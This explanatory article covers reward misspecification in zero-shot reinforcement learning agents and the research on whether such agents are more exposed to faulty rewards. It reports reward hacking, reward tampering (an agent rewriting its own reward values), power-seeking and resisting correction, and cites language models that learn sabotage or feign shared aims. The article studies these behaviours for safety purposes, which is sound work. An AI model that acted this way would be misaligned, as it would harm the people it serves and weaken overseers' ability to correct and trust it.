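# Reward misspecification and exploitation in agents given their reward function after training

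## How an agent can receive its reward function after training

Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward function a person gives a learning agent and the one that would express what the person wants. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, happens when the agent scores well on the reward it has by behaving in ways the person did not want. The textbook cases come from agents that trained for a long time on a single reward. Some newer agents train with no task reward. A user gives them a reward function after training, and they act on it immediately, so a mistake in the reward affects an agent that can already do a great deal. Judging whether this is worse or better than a mistake made before training requires some understanding of how such an agent works.

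### Learning from one reward

Reinforcement learning treats the world as a sequence of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The reward function assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each pair of state and action.

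The agent tries to maximise its return. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines the return as the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

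In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards throughout training and learns one policy fitted to one reward function. A new task requires training again from scratch with many new reward samples, as Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* Goal-conditioned agents are a little more flexible because they practise reaching many different states and receive the particular target after training. But their family of tasks is fixed in advance, so they cannot later handle an instruction to reach one place while avoiding another, or a reward that varies smoothly over the whole environment.

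Touati and colleagues describe a more ambitious target, the zero-shot RL agent, which first learns from reward-free data (recorded states and actions with no reward labels). When someone later specifies a reward function, the agent must return a good policy after only elementary computation. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) explains that this definition rules out fine-tuning and planning at that stage because both produce behaviour that the agent's learned representation did not already contain. Researchers call large versions of these agents behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that, for a fixed environment, outputs approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards with no extra learning or planning.

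With unlimited storage, one could list every possible reward function up to some precision, learn the best policy for each, and look up the right policy when a user provides a reward function. Practical methods use an algebraic shortcut to avoid storing a policy for every reward function.

### For a fixed policy, value is linear in reward

Hold the policy fixed and ask where it leads. The successor measure M(s,a,s′) is the expected discounted time that the policy will spend in state s′ after starting in s with action a. (Multiplying it by 1−γ turns times into shares that add up to one, and these shares form the policy's occupancy measure from that starting point.) The Q-value is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, summed over states:

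Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) r(s′), or in matrix form Q = M r.

M captures everything about the environment and the policy, and r captures everything about the task, so an agent can learn M without knowing r.

A three-state environment from *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) illustrates this. The states can be pictured as a hallway and two rooms. From the hallway the agent can stay, enter room 1 or enter room 2, and it can never leave a room. The table uses γ = 0.9 and a policy that always heads for room 1. For each first action from the hallway, it gives the discounted times and the Q-values for two rewards. Reward A gives 1 per step in room 1 and nothing elsewhere, and reward B is the same except that it gives 3 per step in room 2.

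| First action | Time in hallway | Time in room 1 | Time in room 2 | Q under A | Q under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Enter room 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Enter room 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 27 |

One multiplication per row, with no new experience, is enough to switch from A to B and show that the agent should now enter room 2.

Unlike the value of a fixed policy, the best achievable value is not linear in reward, because the best policy changes with the reward. If only one of the two rooms gives a reward of 1 per step, the best return from the hallway is 9. If both do, the best return is still 9, not 18, because the agent can only be in one room at a time. A zero-shot agent therefore needs the successor measures of a family of policies and a quick way to find the right policy for a given reward.

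An earlier method uses successor features. A designer chooses d features φ(s) of each state and assumes that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·w. The agent learns ψ(s,a), the expected discounted sum of future features, and its Q-values are ψ(s,a)·w. The universal version indexes policies by w, so ψ(s,a,w) gives the successor features of the best policy for those weights. At test time, linear regression of the reward on the features recovers w, and the corresponding policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

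A few well-chosen features can be enough for many tasks. Touati and colleagues give the example of n states arranged in a ring, with actions that step left or right. Two features, a sine and a cosine of the position, are enough to produce optimal policies for reaching any of the n states. Features that look natural can still fail. In their maze experiments, agents using the plain (x,y) coordinates as features could not solve goal-reaching tasks at all, because no weighted sum of x and y has a peak at a point in the interior.

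### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features by hand. Their forward-backward (FB) representation learns two functions together. The forward function F(s,a,z) takes a state, an action and a list of d numbers z, and returns d numbers that summarise where the agent will go. The backward function B(s′) returns d numbers that summarise how one gets to s′. Their product approximates the successor measure:

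M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data. A large product means that the agent will spend much time in s′ relative to how common s′ is in the data. The list z, the task vector, selects the policy. For each z, the policy π_z takes in every state the action with the largest F(s,a,z)·z.

Training needs transitions but no rewards. The algorithm draws a random z, a recorded step from s to the next state, and an unrelated state s′ from the dataset. It then adjusts F and B to better satisfy a recursion: the discounted time the agent will spend in s′ equals one if the agent is there now, or zero otherwise, plus γ times the expected discounted time counted from the next state.

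The description "trained without rewards" needs a small qualification, because every random z stands for some artificial task. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore class FB as "pseudo reward-free". The rewards for these tasks are arbitrary and give no information about what a user will later ask for.

When a reward function arrives, the agent computes

z_r = E[r(s)B(s)],

the average over training states of the reward multiplied by the backward vector, and runs the policy for that z. That is the whole of test-time inference. Why it works takes a few lines. If the product of F and B matches the successor measure exactly, then the Q-value of any policy π_z under reward r is

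Q(s,a) = Σ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s,a,z)·z_r.

The single vector z_r now replaces the sum over all future states. The policy whose task vector is z_r has Q-values F(s,a,z_r)·z_r, and by construction it takes the action with the highest of these Q-values in every state. A policy with that property is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that, for every bounded reward function r, a perfectly trained FB representation makes the policy for z_r optimal, in both discrete and continuous environments.

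The theorem also covers approximate F and B. If their product differs from the true ratio of M to ρ by at most ε on average over the data, for every starting point, the resulting policy's return is at most 3ε‖r‖/(1−γ) below optimal, where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward. For example, if γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and ‖r‖ is at most 1, the return is at most 0.3 below optimal, and the highest possible return is 10.

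How small ε can get depends on d. Exact FB representations exist in a finite environment if d is large enough, and Zheng and colleagues show that d must be at least the number of state-action pairs. That number is nine for the hallway with two rooms and infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. They also prove that with any smaller d, the error in the predicted optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. This is consistent with the earlier bound, which grows with both ε and the size of the reward.

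They also question whether training reaches a solution where one exists. F determines the policies, and the policies determine what F has to predict, so the target moves as learning proceeds. The usual convergence proof for value learning fails because of this circularity, and whether the algorithm converges remains open. Zheng and colleagues trained FB for 100,000 gradient steps in the three-state environment, and its error in the successor-measure ratio levelled off at about 0.04. A simplified variant, which learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data, brought all its errors to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. This variant makes only one round of improvement on that policy, as the table above did, so it can miss optimal behaviour that needs several. It still scored higher than FB on average in eight of ten benchmark domains.

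The optimality theorem therefore describes an ideal agent, which real agents approach to varying degrees. In 2023 Touati and colleagues tested FB on 13 tasks in four simulated environments, with task vectors of 50 or 100 numbers. Averaged over tasks and datasets, it reached 81 percent of the score of a conventional agent trained on the same data with the task's rewards attached. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained an FB agent in a simulator, using about forty long recordings of human motion as a guide to style. Given rewards for body velocity, wrist height or pelvis height, the robot walked, raised its arms or crouched without retraining. Li, Luo and colleagues also built some human preferences into the training. They added penalties for physically unsafe behaviour, such as pushing joints to their limits, and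 a term that favours human-like movement. Both continue to apply whatever reward the user later supplies.

### How a reward reaches the agent

The most direct way to specify a reward is for the user to write a formula, r(s), as a function of the state. A program evaluates r(s) on stored training states, and the average of r(s)B(s) over those states gives the task vector. This average is linear in r, so adding two rewards adds their task vectors. Li and colleagues combined a reward for walking backwards with one for raising the arms, and their robot did both at once.

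A user who has no formula can label examples instead. For most of their test tasks, Touati and colleagues gave the agent 10,000 states, each labelled with a reward. Single labelled observations may not be enough when the agent sees only part of the state at any moment, so *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a small set of short trajectories, each with a reward that depends on its final state. Labels can come from a sensor or a person, and nobody has to state the rule behind them. However, the labelled states should follow the same distribution as the training data, or the average needs a correction.

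Specifying a goal state is even simpler. To reach state g, the agent sets z = B(g). Touati and Ollivier also combined these vectors. Adding the vectors of two targets sent the agent to the nearer one, and subtracting the vectors of forbidden states, multiplied by a constant λ, made it avoid them. To follow a recorded motion, the agent treats it much like a moving goal, computing a new task vector at every step from the next stretch of the recording.

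Most users would prefer to describe what they want in words, but a person or program must then translate the description into a form the agent can use. Li and colleagues consider their reward interface receptive to language prompts because a person or program can turn "crouch" into a reward on pelvis height. *OMG* (2026) instead converts language, audio or human movement into reference motions that a humanoid robot can follow. In both cases, the translation determines what the agent will pursue, and a misunderstanding at that step happens before the agent has received anything.

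### Intended, supplied and effective reward

These routes make it useful to distinguish three reward functions. The intended reward is what would express the user's wishes, and usually nobody writes it down. The supplied reward, or proxy, is the one the user gives the agent. The effective reward is what the agent optimises after compressing the supplied reward into a task vector. For an FB agent, the effective reward is approximately B(s)·z, the weighted sum of B's d components that best approximates the supplied reward. Training normalises B so that these components are roughly uncorrelated and of equal size, and trains the policy for z to maximise approximately this sum.

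Suppose a robot can reach a charging point in five steps through a wet patch, which it enters at the third step, or in eight steps by a dry route. Its owner never wants it in the water. She gives it a reward of 1 for every step at the charging point and −λ for a step in the wet patch, and picks λ = 1 because that looks like a fair penalty. At γ = 0.9, the dry route is worth 4.30 and the wet route is worth 5.90 − 0.73λ, or 5.18, so the robot goes through the water. It would take the dry route only if λ were above about 2.2. The constant that Touati and Ollivier use for forbidden states is also set by hand, and it has to make up for how often each state occurs in the data, which the person setting it may not know.

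The owner's reward is misspecified because it differs from the one she intended, and the robot's shortcut exploits the difference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) likewise calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences, and uses "reward hacking" for cases where a policy gains high reward by exploiting the mismatch. The robot computed the better route under the numbers it had, and the definition doesn't require an agent to know that it is doing anything wrong.

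A gap between supplied and effective reward is a different fault. The owner might choose λ = 3 and still see her robot in the water, because the compression, which always discards some information when d is small, spread the penalty thinly over the neighbouring floor. Sometimes none of the supplied reward can be represented. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) describes a controller for the G1 robot whose backward function B takes only the robot's own joints and body parts as input. A user can write a good reward for moving a cube or opening a door, but the controller cannot express it because B cannot represent those objects, so changing the formula would not help. Anyone who sees such an agent misbehave has to establish which of the two gaps is responsible before drawing conclusions about reward hacking.

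### Other agents that fit the description, and three views

FB agents are the clearest example of agents that receive their reward function after training, but two other kinds of system can do so too. The first is a planner with a learned world model. It learns from experience how states follow one another, predicts the results of many action sequences, scores them with a reward function and carries out the best. The same world model can be used for a new task by replacing the reward function. Di Ventura and colleagues would not call this zero-shot, because the planner has to search again for every reward, but it is similarly vulnerable to a wrong reward. Ngo and colleagues observe that if the reward model is biased, a better world model can lead to worse results, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. The second is a language model that receives a scoring rule in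 its prompt, such as a marking scheme, and writes to satisfy it.

All of these agents raise two questions. The first is whether a wrong or exploitable reward is more dangerous when an agent can act immediately on any reward than when it has trained on that one. The second is whether training on reward-free data reduces the danger, for instance by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people have already seen.

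One view is that agents given their reward function after training are more vulnerable to errors in it, because a general optimiser immediately and competently pursues the wrong reward, with no training run during which someone might notice. A second view is that such errors are easier to avoid in these agents, since a user can quickly test, inspect and replace the reward, and the agent's abilities and habits come from data that the faulty reward did not affect. A third view is that the agent should treat the supplied reward as evidence about the intended reward rather than as an order, and act cautiously wherever that evidence leaves the user's wishes in doubt.

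## The case that these agents are more exposed to a wrong reward

Someone who trains a robot on a single reward function can watch it learn, and can stop it and re-examine the reward if it starts to behave oddly. There is no such chance with a zero-shot agent, so the first sign of a mistake may be the damage it causes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward, watch what happens and then correct it. Correcting the reward does little good if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment in the first round.

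This worry rests on the missing training period, on mathematical results about what an agent does with an imperfect reward, and on experiments in which more capable agents did worse by their designers' standards. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning in general, so applying it to zero-shot agents is an inference.

### The agent does not hedge

Many reward functions must compress to the same task vector, so the agent cannot tell which one the user supplied. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, considers an agent trained to maximize its average return over a prior distribution of rewards. His Proposition 2 states that the best policy for a task vector z is the optimal policy for r_z, the mean of all rewards that compress to z, weighted by their probability under the prior.

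The proof needs only the linearity of value in reward for a fixed policy. If d(s) is the policy's occupancy measure, its return under a reward r is Σ d(s) r(s), divided by 1−γ. Now average over the rewards that share z:

E[Σ d(s) r(s) | z] = Σ d(s) E[r(s) | z] = Σ d(s) r_z(s).

The average can move inside the sum because the agent uses the same policy for all these rewards, so d is the same for each. The policy's average return over the group therefore equals its return under the single reward r_z. A policy that maximises one maximises the other, however widely the rewards vary around their mean.

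Suppose that state A is worth 10 per step under nine-tenths of the rewards that share z and −50 under the rest, while state B is worth 3 under all of them. The mean reward at A is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the agent goes to A and stays there, without dividing its time between A and B or waiting to find out more. Ollivier calls such policies "sharp". If the agent can reach the state where r_z is highest, it goes straight there, and noise in the computation of z does not change this. He also analyses the extreme case of an agent that has only one feature and can reach any state and remain there. With γ close to 1 and a Gaussian prior, the best this agent can do is check the reward at two states and go to the better one.

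A penalty on variance in the training objective would change the result. Without one, the method assumes, as Ollivier states, that "at test time, the reward function is fully known". If it is not fully known, he suggests that meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt from experience of a new task, probably suits the problem better.

Proposition 2 shows that training on a whole distribution of rewards does not by itself make an agent cautious. It does not show that zero-shot agents are less cautious than conventional ones, since a conventional agent that has fully learned one reward also goes straight to that reward's maximum. The proposition covers only the uncertainty that compression creates about which reward the user supplied. The agent does not represent the separate uncertainty about whether the user supplied the right reward. FB agents train on a different objective,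 so the proposition does not apply to them exactly, but a perfectly trained FB agent goes just as directly to the maximum of the reward it is given.

### Few wrong rewards are safe to optimise

Optimising the wrong reward would do no harm if a policy that scored better on it never scored worse on the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this condition. It calls two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set has the same return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same way.

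Their main theorem is that in any finite environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set is open if any policy in it stays in the set when its action probabilities are changed slightly in any way. The set of all policies contains an open set, so if the supplied and intended rewards are both non-trivial, they are unhackable over all policies only if they rank every policy the same way.

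Return is linear in a policy's discounted visits to each state and action, so each reward has a direction in the space of those visits along which return rises fastest. For two rewards, let a and b be these directions, restricted to changes that policies can actually make and scaled to length one. If a and b differ, a step in the direction a − b raises the first return and lowers the second, each in proportion to 1 − a·b. An open set of policies always has room for a small step in this direction. If a and b are identical, there is no such step, but the rewards are then equivalent.

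Skalse and colleagues show that considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the set of policies within any fixed positive margin of the optimum still contains an open set. The same is true of the set of policies that are nearly, but not quite, deterministic.

Hacking is easier to rule out when the set of policies is finite. If the set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any intended reward there is some non-trivial supplied reward that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the supplied reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two of the robot's eight deterministic policies in the opposite order to the owner's reward. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the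 attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2.

Even the safe version is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the supplied reward and 1 on the intended one. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both, so switching from the kitchen to this policy raises the supplied reward and lowers the intended one.

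Enlarging the set of policies can add a pair that the true reward and the given reward rank in opposite orders, but it can never remove one. So the more policies an agent can follow, the fewer errors in its reward are certain to be harmless, and this is the strongest support the theorem gives to the view that these agents are more exposed. But the theorem for open sets does not directly apply to an FB agent, which has only finitely many deterministic policies in a finite environment. The result for finite sets does apply, but it guarantees only that some imperfect reward is safe, not that the user will pick it. The theorem also does not show that conventional training is safer, since a conventional learner can in principle search the whole space of policies.

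Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only problem is that some elaborate behaviour scores low on the supplied reward and high on the intended one. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward could count as hackable because it gives little credit for solving climate change, but the robot's failure to do so is not a cause for alarm. Hackability shows that optimisation could make things worse, but how often it does is an empirical question.

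### Agents that can pursue many goals

The theorem does not specify what kind of harm to expect. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that agents which can pursue many goals tend to stay active and keep their options open. In their small example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can either run into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

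| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

An agent that picks the best outcome dies in two of the six cases and survives in four. For each case where it dies, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's gives a case where it survives, and swapping the ghost's value with the apple's instead gives a different case where it survives.

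A decision procedure with adjustable parameters, such as the values of outcomes, is n-retargetable from outcome set A to outcome set B if, for every setting that favours A, n rearrangements of the values make it favour B. The rearranged settings must be permissible, and no two may coincide. Turner and Tadepalli prove that among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. For a robot with ten possible final outcomes, one of which is being switched off, only one in ten assignments of ten distinct values makes being switched off the best outcome.

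The procedure need not be an optimiser, since choosing an outcome at random also satisfies the definition, though always running into the ghost does not. "Seeking power" here means moving to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of rewards, and such states usually lead to more outcomes. In his dissertation, Turner drew a strong conclusion from these theorems, that a very intelligent agent would very probably resist correction because most possible goals conflict with human ones.

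Turner and Tadepalli treat the training process in reinforcement learning as retargetable, since a designer can change the reward, train again and get a different policy. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, is probably highly retargetable. They speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because they are retargetable. With a zero-shot agent, the user can retarget the trained agent itself. Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss such agents, but their definition of retargetability comes close to describing what the designers of zero-shot agents are trying to build.

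The theorem counts rearrangements, but people do not write rewards by shuffling values at random. A user who asks a humanoid robot to crouch and keep still has chosen one of the rare rewards that favour doing very little. The theorem also requires the rearranged settings to be permissible. As Touati and colleagues point out, a zero-shot agent with a task vector of length d is exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, and most shuffled rewards lie outside that family. For example, a controller cannot be retargeted towards opening a door if its task vector has no way to represent the door.

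In a footnote to his paper with Tadepalli, Turner adds his own reservation that training a network with rewards does not ensure that the finished network pursues reward. He was thinking of agents trained with rewards, and it is less clear how far the reservation applies to an FB agent, which computes its policy from the reward it receives.

### More capable agents that did worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether greater capability makes a faulty reward more harmful. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some of the rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and some measured the right quantity in too small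 an area. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the intended one.

The experiments varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, over two to four orders of magnitude in parameter count. They also tested longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the intended reward, and in four of those five the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour.

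In one case, self-driving cars had to join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the slip road instead. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down, but it left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck on the slip road.

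In the other cases, whether the result was harmful depends more on whose intentions count. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital admissions and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse because the intended reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a crisis. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the medical risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more, which is worse only for a patient who cares mainly about cost. In four cases larger networks did no worse. One of these rewarded a *Riverraid* plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the agents that flew better also scored more points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless.

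In most cases the faulty and intended rewards were strongly and positively correlated, so a user comparing them on ordinary behaviour would have found little wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined a proxy as a reward that correlates with the intended one on the states and actions a base policy visits. It counts the proxy as hackable if optimising it gives a lower intended return than the base policy achieved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under it, an agent can fail some comparisons between policies without counting as a reward hacker, as long as its intended return is no lower than the base policy's.

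The 2022 experiments trained agents separately on each faulty reward, so none of them was a zero-shot agent. The results still bear on zero-shot agents because they link harm to capability, and a zero-shot agent applies its full capability to a reward it has never trained on. The experiments also give some evidence that a training period, which zero-shot agents lack, is useful. In *Riverraid*, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth flight, the intended score rose at first and fell only after longer training. Someone watching that run could have stopped it near the peak, but a zero-shot agent has no earlier version to go back to.

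### One policy or all of them

After training an agent on a faulty reward, a developer still has a chance to catch the mistake. The developer can run the single trained policy a thousand times in a simulator, show the results to people who know what the task is for, and refuse to release it. Skalse and colleagues recommend something close to this. They say learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so developers should use them to obtain a policy in a controlled setting and validate that policy before deploying it.

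The developer of a zero-shot agent cannot follow this advice, because the policy does not exist until a user supplies a reward. The developer can test only a sample of possible rewards. Touati and colleagues used task vectors of two sizes, the smaller of which has 50 numbers. Trying only one positive and one negative value for each number gives 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. A simulator testing a thousand per second would take about 36,000 years to try them all.

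Testing an agent on a random sample of rewards gives some assurance, as random tests do for ordinary software. If the agent passes 3,000 tests on randomly drawn rewards, its failure rate on rewards drawn in the same way is below about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But users' rewards do not come from the distribution the developer sampled, and a mistaken reward may be unlike anything in it.

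Good behaviour under one reward also doesn't guarantee good behaviour under a similar one. The robot from the previous section, which could reach its charging point through a wet patch or by a longer dry route, takes the dry route only when the penalty for water is above about 2.2. A developer who tests a penalty of 2.3 sees the robot keep out of the water, but a user who later chooses 2.1 gets a robot that walks through it. The agent has worked correctly in both cases. Only someone who knows that the owner never wants the robot in the water can tell that the second case is a failure, and that person is the user, who chooses the penalty after the developer's tests are over.

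Automatic monitoring might do some of this work. Pan and colleagues tested a simple form of it on five tasks, using several detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people have already checked. A detector's score was its chance of rating a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. Monitoring a zero-shot agent this way is harder, because a policy that is trustworthy for walking is a poor standard for crouching, and people would have to check a new trusted policy for each kind of task.

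The testing argument is the strongest part of the first view because it does not assume superhuman ability or depend on which rewards are typical. It does assume that it is up to the developer to find the mistake, and that nobody examines the policy after the user supplies a reward and before the agent acts on it.

### How capable the agents are

Present zero-shot agents may already be good enough to be dangerous in this way. In the first large tests, Touati and colleagues found that FB reached 81 percent of a conventional agent's score on average, and 85 percent with a good dataset.

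Later methods have scored higher. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that scored 663 in one setting, where FB scored 650, and 132 in another, where FB scored 22. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) reports an average gain of 20 percent over existing methods from choosing practice tasks that fit the behaviour in the data. Some of the remaining shortfall arises only when the user supplies a reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that fitting the task vector by ordinary regression can misestimate the highest rewards and so select the wrong policy. The paper's replacement for ordinary regression improves performance with almost no overhead.

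Performance remains uneven. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports returns for a simulated two-legged walker on a benchmark with a maximum return of 1,000. FB scored 918 for standing, 779 for walking and 381 for running. The best of the other methods reached 876 for walking and 451 for running. These raw returns cannot be used to update the figure of 85 percent because they don't include a conventional agent's results on the same data.

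A more serious weakness appears when the environment changes. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a grid whose layout they could shuffle. Zero-shot agents adapted to new rewards as long as the layout stayed fixed. When the training data covered several layouts, performance collapsed because the agents could not tell which layout they were in and learned an average policy that suited none of them.

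The same problem appeared in a simulation of the G1 humanoid. An agent trained under normal conditions tracked recorded movements with an average joint error of 117, which rose to 195 with unfamiliar wind and gravity. Training under varied conditions reduced the error under unfamiliar conditions to 152 but raised the error under familiar ones to 133. Adding a component that infers the current conditions from recent experience lowered the errors to 146 under unfamiliar conditions and 122 under familiar ones.

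These shortcomings offer little protection against a wrong reward. The benchmarks measure success on the supplied reward, and an agent with a somewhat lower score may behave safely or harmfully. In the charging example, the dry route earns 83 percent of what the wet route earns, so one cannot tell from an average score of 85 percent which route a robot would take. A robot that misunderstands its environment, for example by misjudging the wind, may fail at what the user asked for and also do something the user never wanted. And a zero-shot agent does respond to new rewards in the one environment its developer trained it for, which is where a user is most likely to deploy it.

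Another experiment by Grigsby and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They trained agents on 10,000 variants of the simulated walker, using only a reward for walking forwards, and then supplied other rewards. On the familiar task, their agent did noticeably worse in its zero-shot mode than a conventional meta-learning agent. When the rewards were for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, the conventional agent failed to follow them, while the zero-shot mode kept improving with experience. If one of those unfamiliar rewards had been wrong, the zero-shot mode would have been more exposed. However, an observer would have had some time to step in, because the agent worked out its task vector from rewards it collected over as many as 30 episodes. An observer would not have that time with an agent that receives a formula and computes its task vector from stored data.

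## The case that separating training from reward makes errors easier to avoid

If the reward is supplied after training, errors in it cannot affect what the agent learned during training. An agent that applies a fixed formula to predicted states also has little reason to interfere with how its reward is measured. Finally, a user with a simulator can see what behavior a reward produces and change the reward before a real robot moves. This restores some of the time for observing the agent that is lost when there is no training period with the reward.

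### Shaped by a proxy or selected by it

Conventional training uses the supplied reward to update the agent's network very many times. Each update makes actions that earned reward more likely, including those that earned it only because the reward was faulty. Suppose the charging robot trains with a penalty of 1 for the wet patch, and by the end its network favours the wet route. If the owner then raises the penalty to 3 and continues training, the robot has to unlearn that preference.

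A zero-shot agent already has its policies when it is given a reward, and the reward only determines which one it uses. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 switches the agent from a policy that goes through the water to one that takes the dry route, provided the compression preserves the penalty. The learned functions F and B stay the same, so no effect of the first reward remains after the change.

Separating training from reward matters most if exploiting a reward during training has wider effects on an agent. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that language models which learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to behave worse, for example by committing sabotage or pretending to share their trainers' aims. It is unclear whether robot controllers generalise in this way, but if they do, an agent that never trained on a faulty task reward would avoid the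 problem.

An agent given its reward function after training would still have trained on artificial rewards, each represented by a random task vector. It therefore doesn't learn to pursue any one proxy, but it spends its whole training learning to find the highest-scoring behaviour for whatever reward it is given. It needs that skill both to be useful and to exploit a faulty reward.

The fault in the supplied reward therefore does as much harm as before. If the wet route scores best, a well-trained agent of either kind takes it. Exploitation also doesn't require learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking during training from reward hacking during use, when the model's parameters are fixed. In one case during use, a model repeatedly revised its output for an automatic evaluator, and the score kept rising while the true quality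 fell. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such failures as a structural consequence of capable models optimising proxies, rather than a product of particular training choices.

The first argument does show that a zero-shot agent is easy to correct once someone notices the error. Changing the reward formula removes the old error completely.

### Reasons to interfere with the reward

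An agent can also score well by altering the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. A robot might rewrite the program that computes its reward or feed that program false information, for instance by covering a camera. Everitt and colleagues distinguish both from gaming a reward function that the agent leaves alone.

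The main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the numbers between +1 and −1. With two rocks and one diamond, the highest reward per step is 2 under the initial function and 1 under the correct one. If the agent sets both numbers to +1 and gathers everything, it receives 3 per step, so an agent that maximises the reward it will receive does that.

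Everitt and colleagues analyse such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. In the diagram for this agent, one chain of arrows runs from its action to the next state and then to the reward. A second runs from its action to the reward function used at the next step, and then to the reward. The agent can therefore gain reward by changing its reward function, without doing anything useful. If no chain to the reward passes through some quantity, the agent has no reason to change that quantity, but the presence of a chain shows only that the agent may have a reason.

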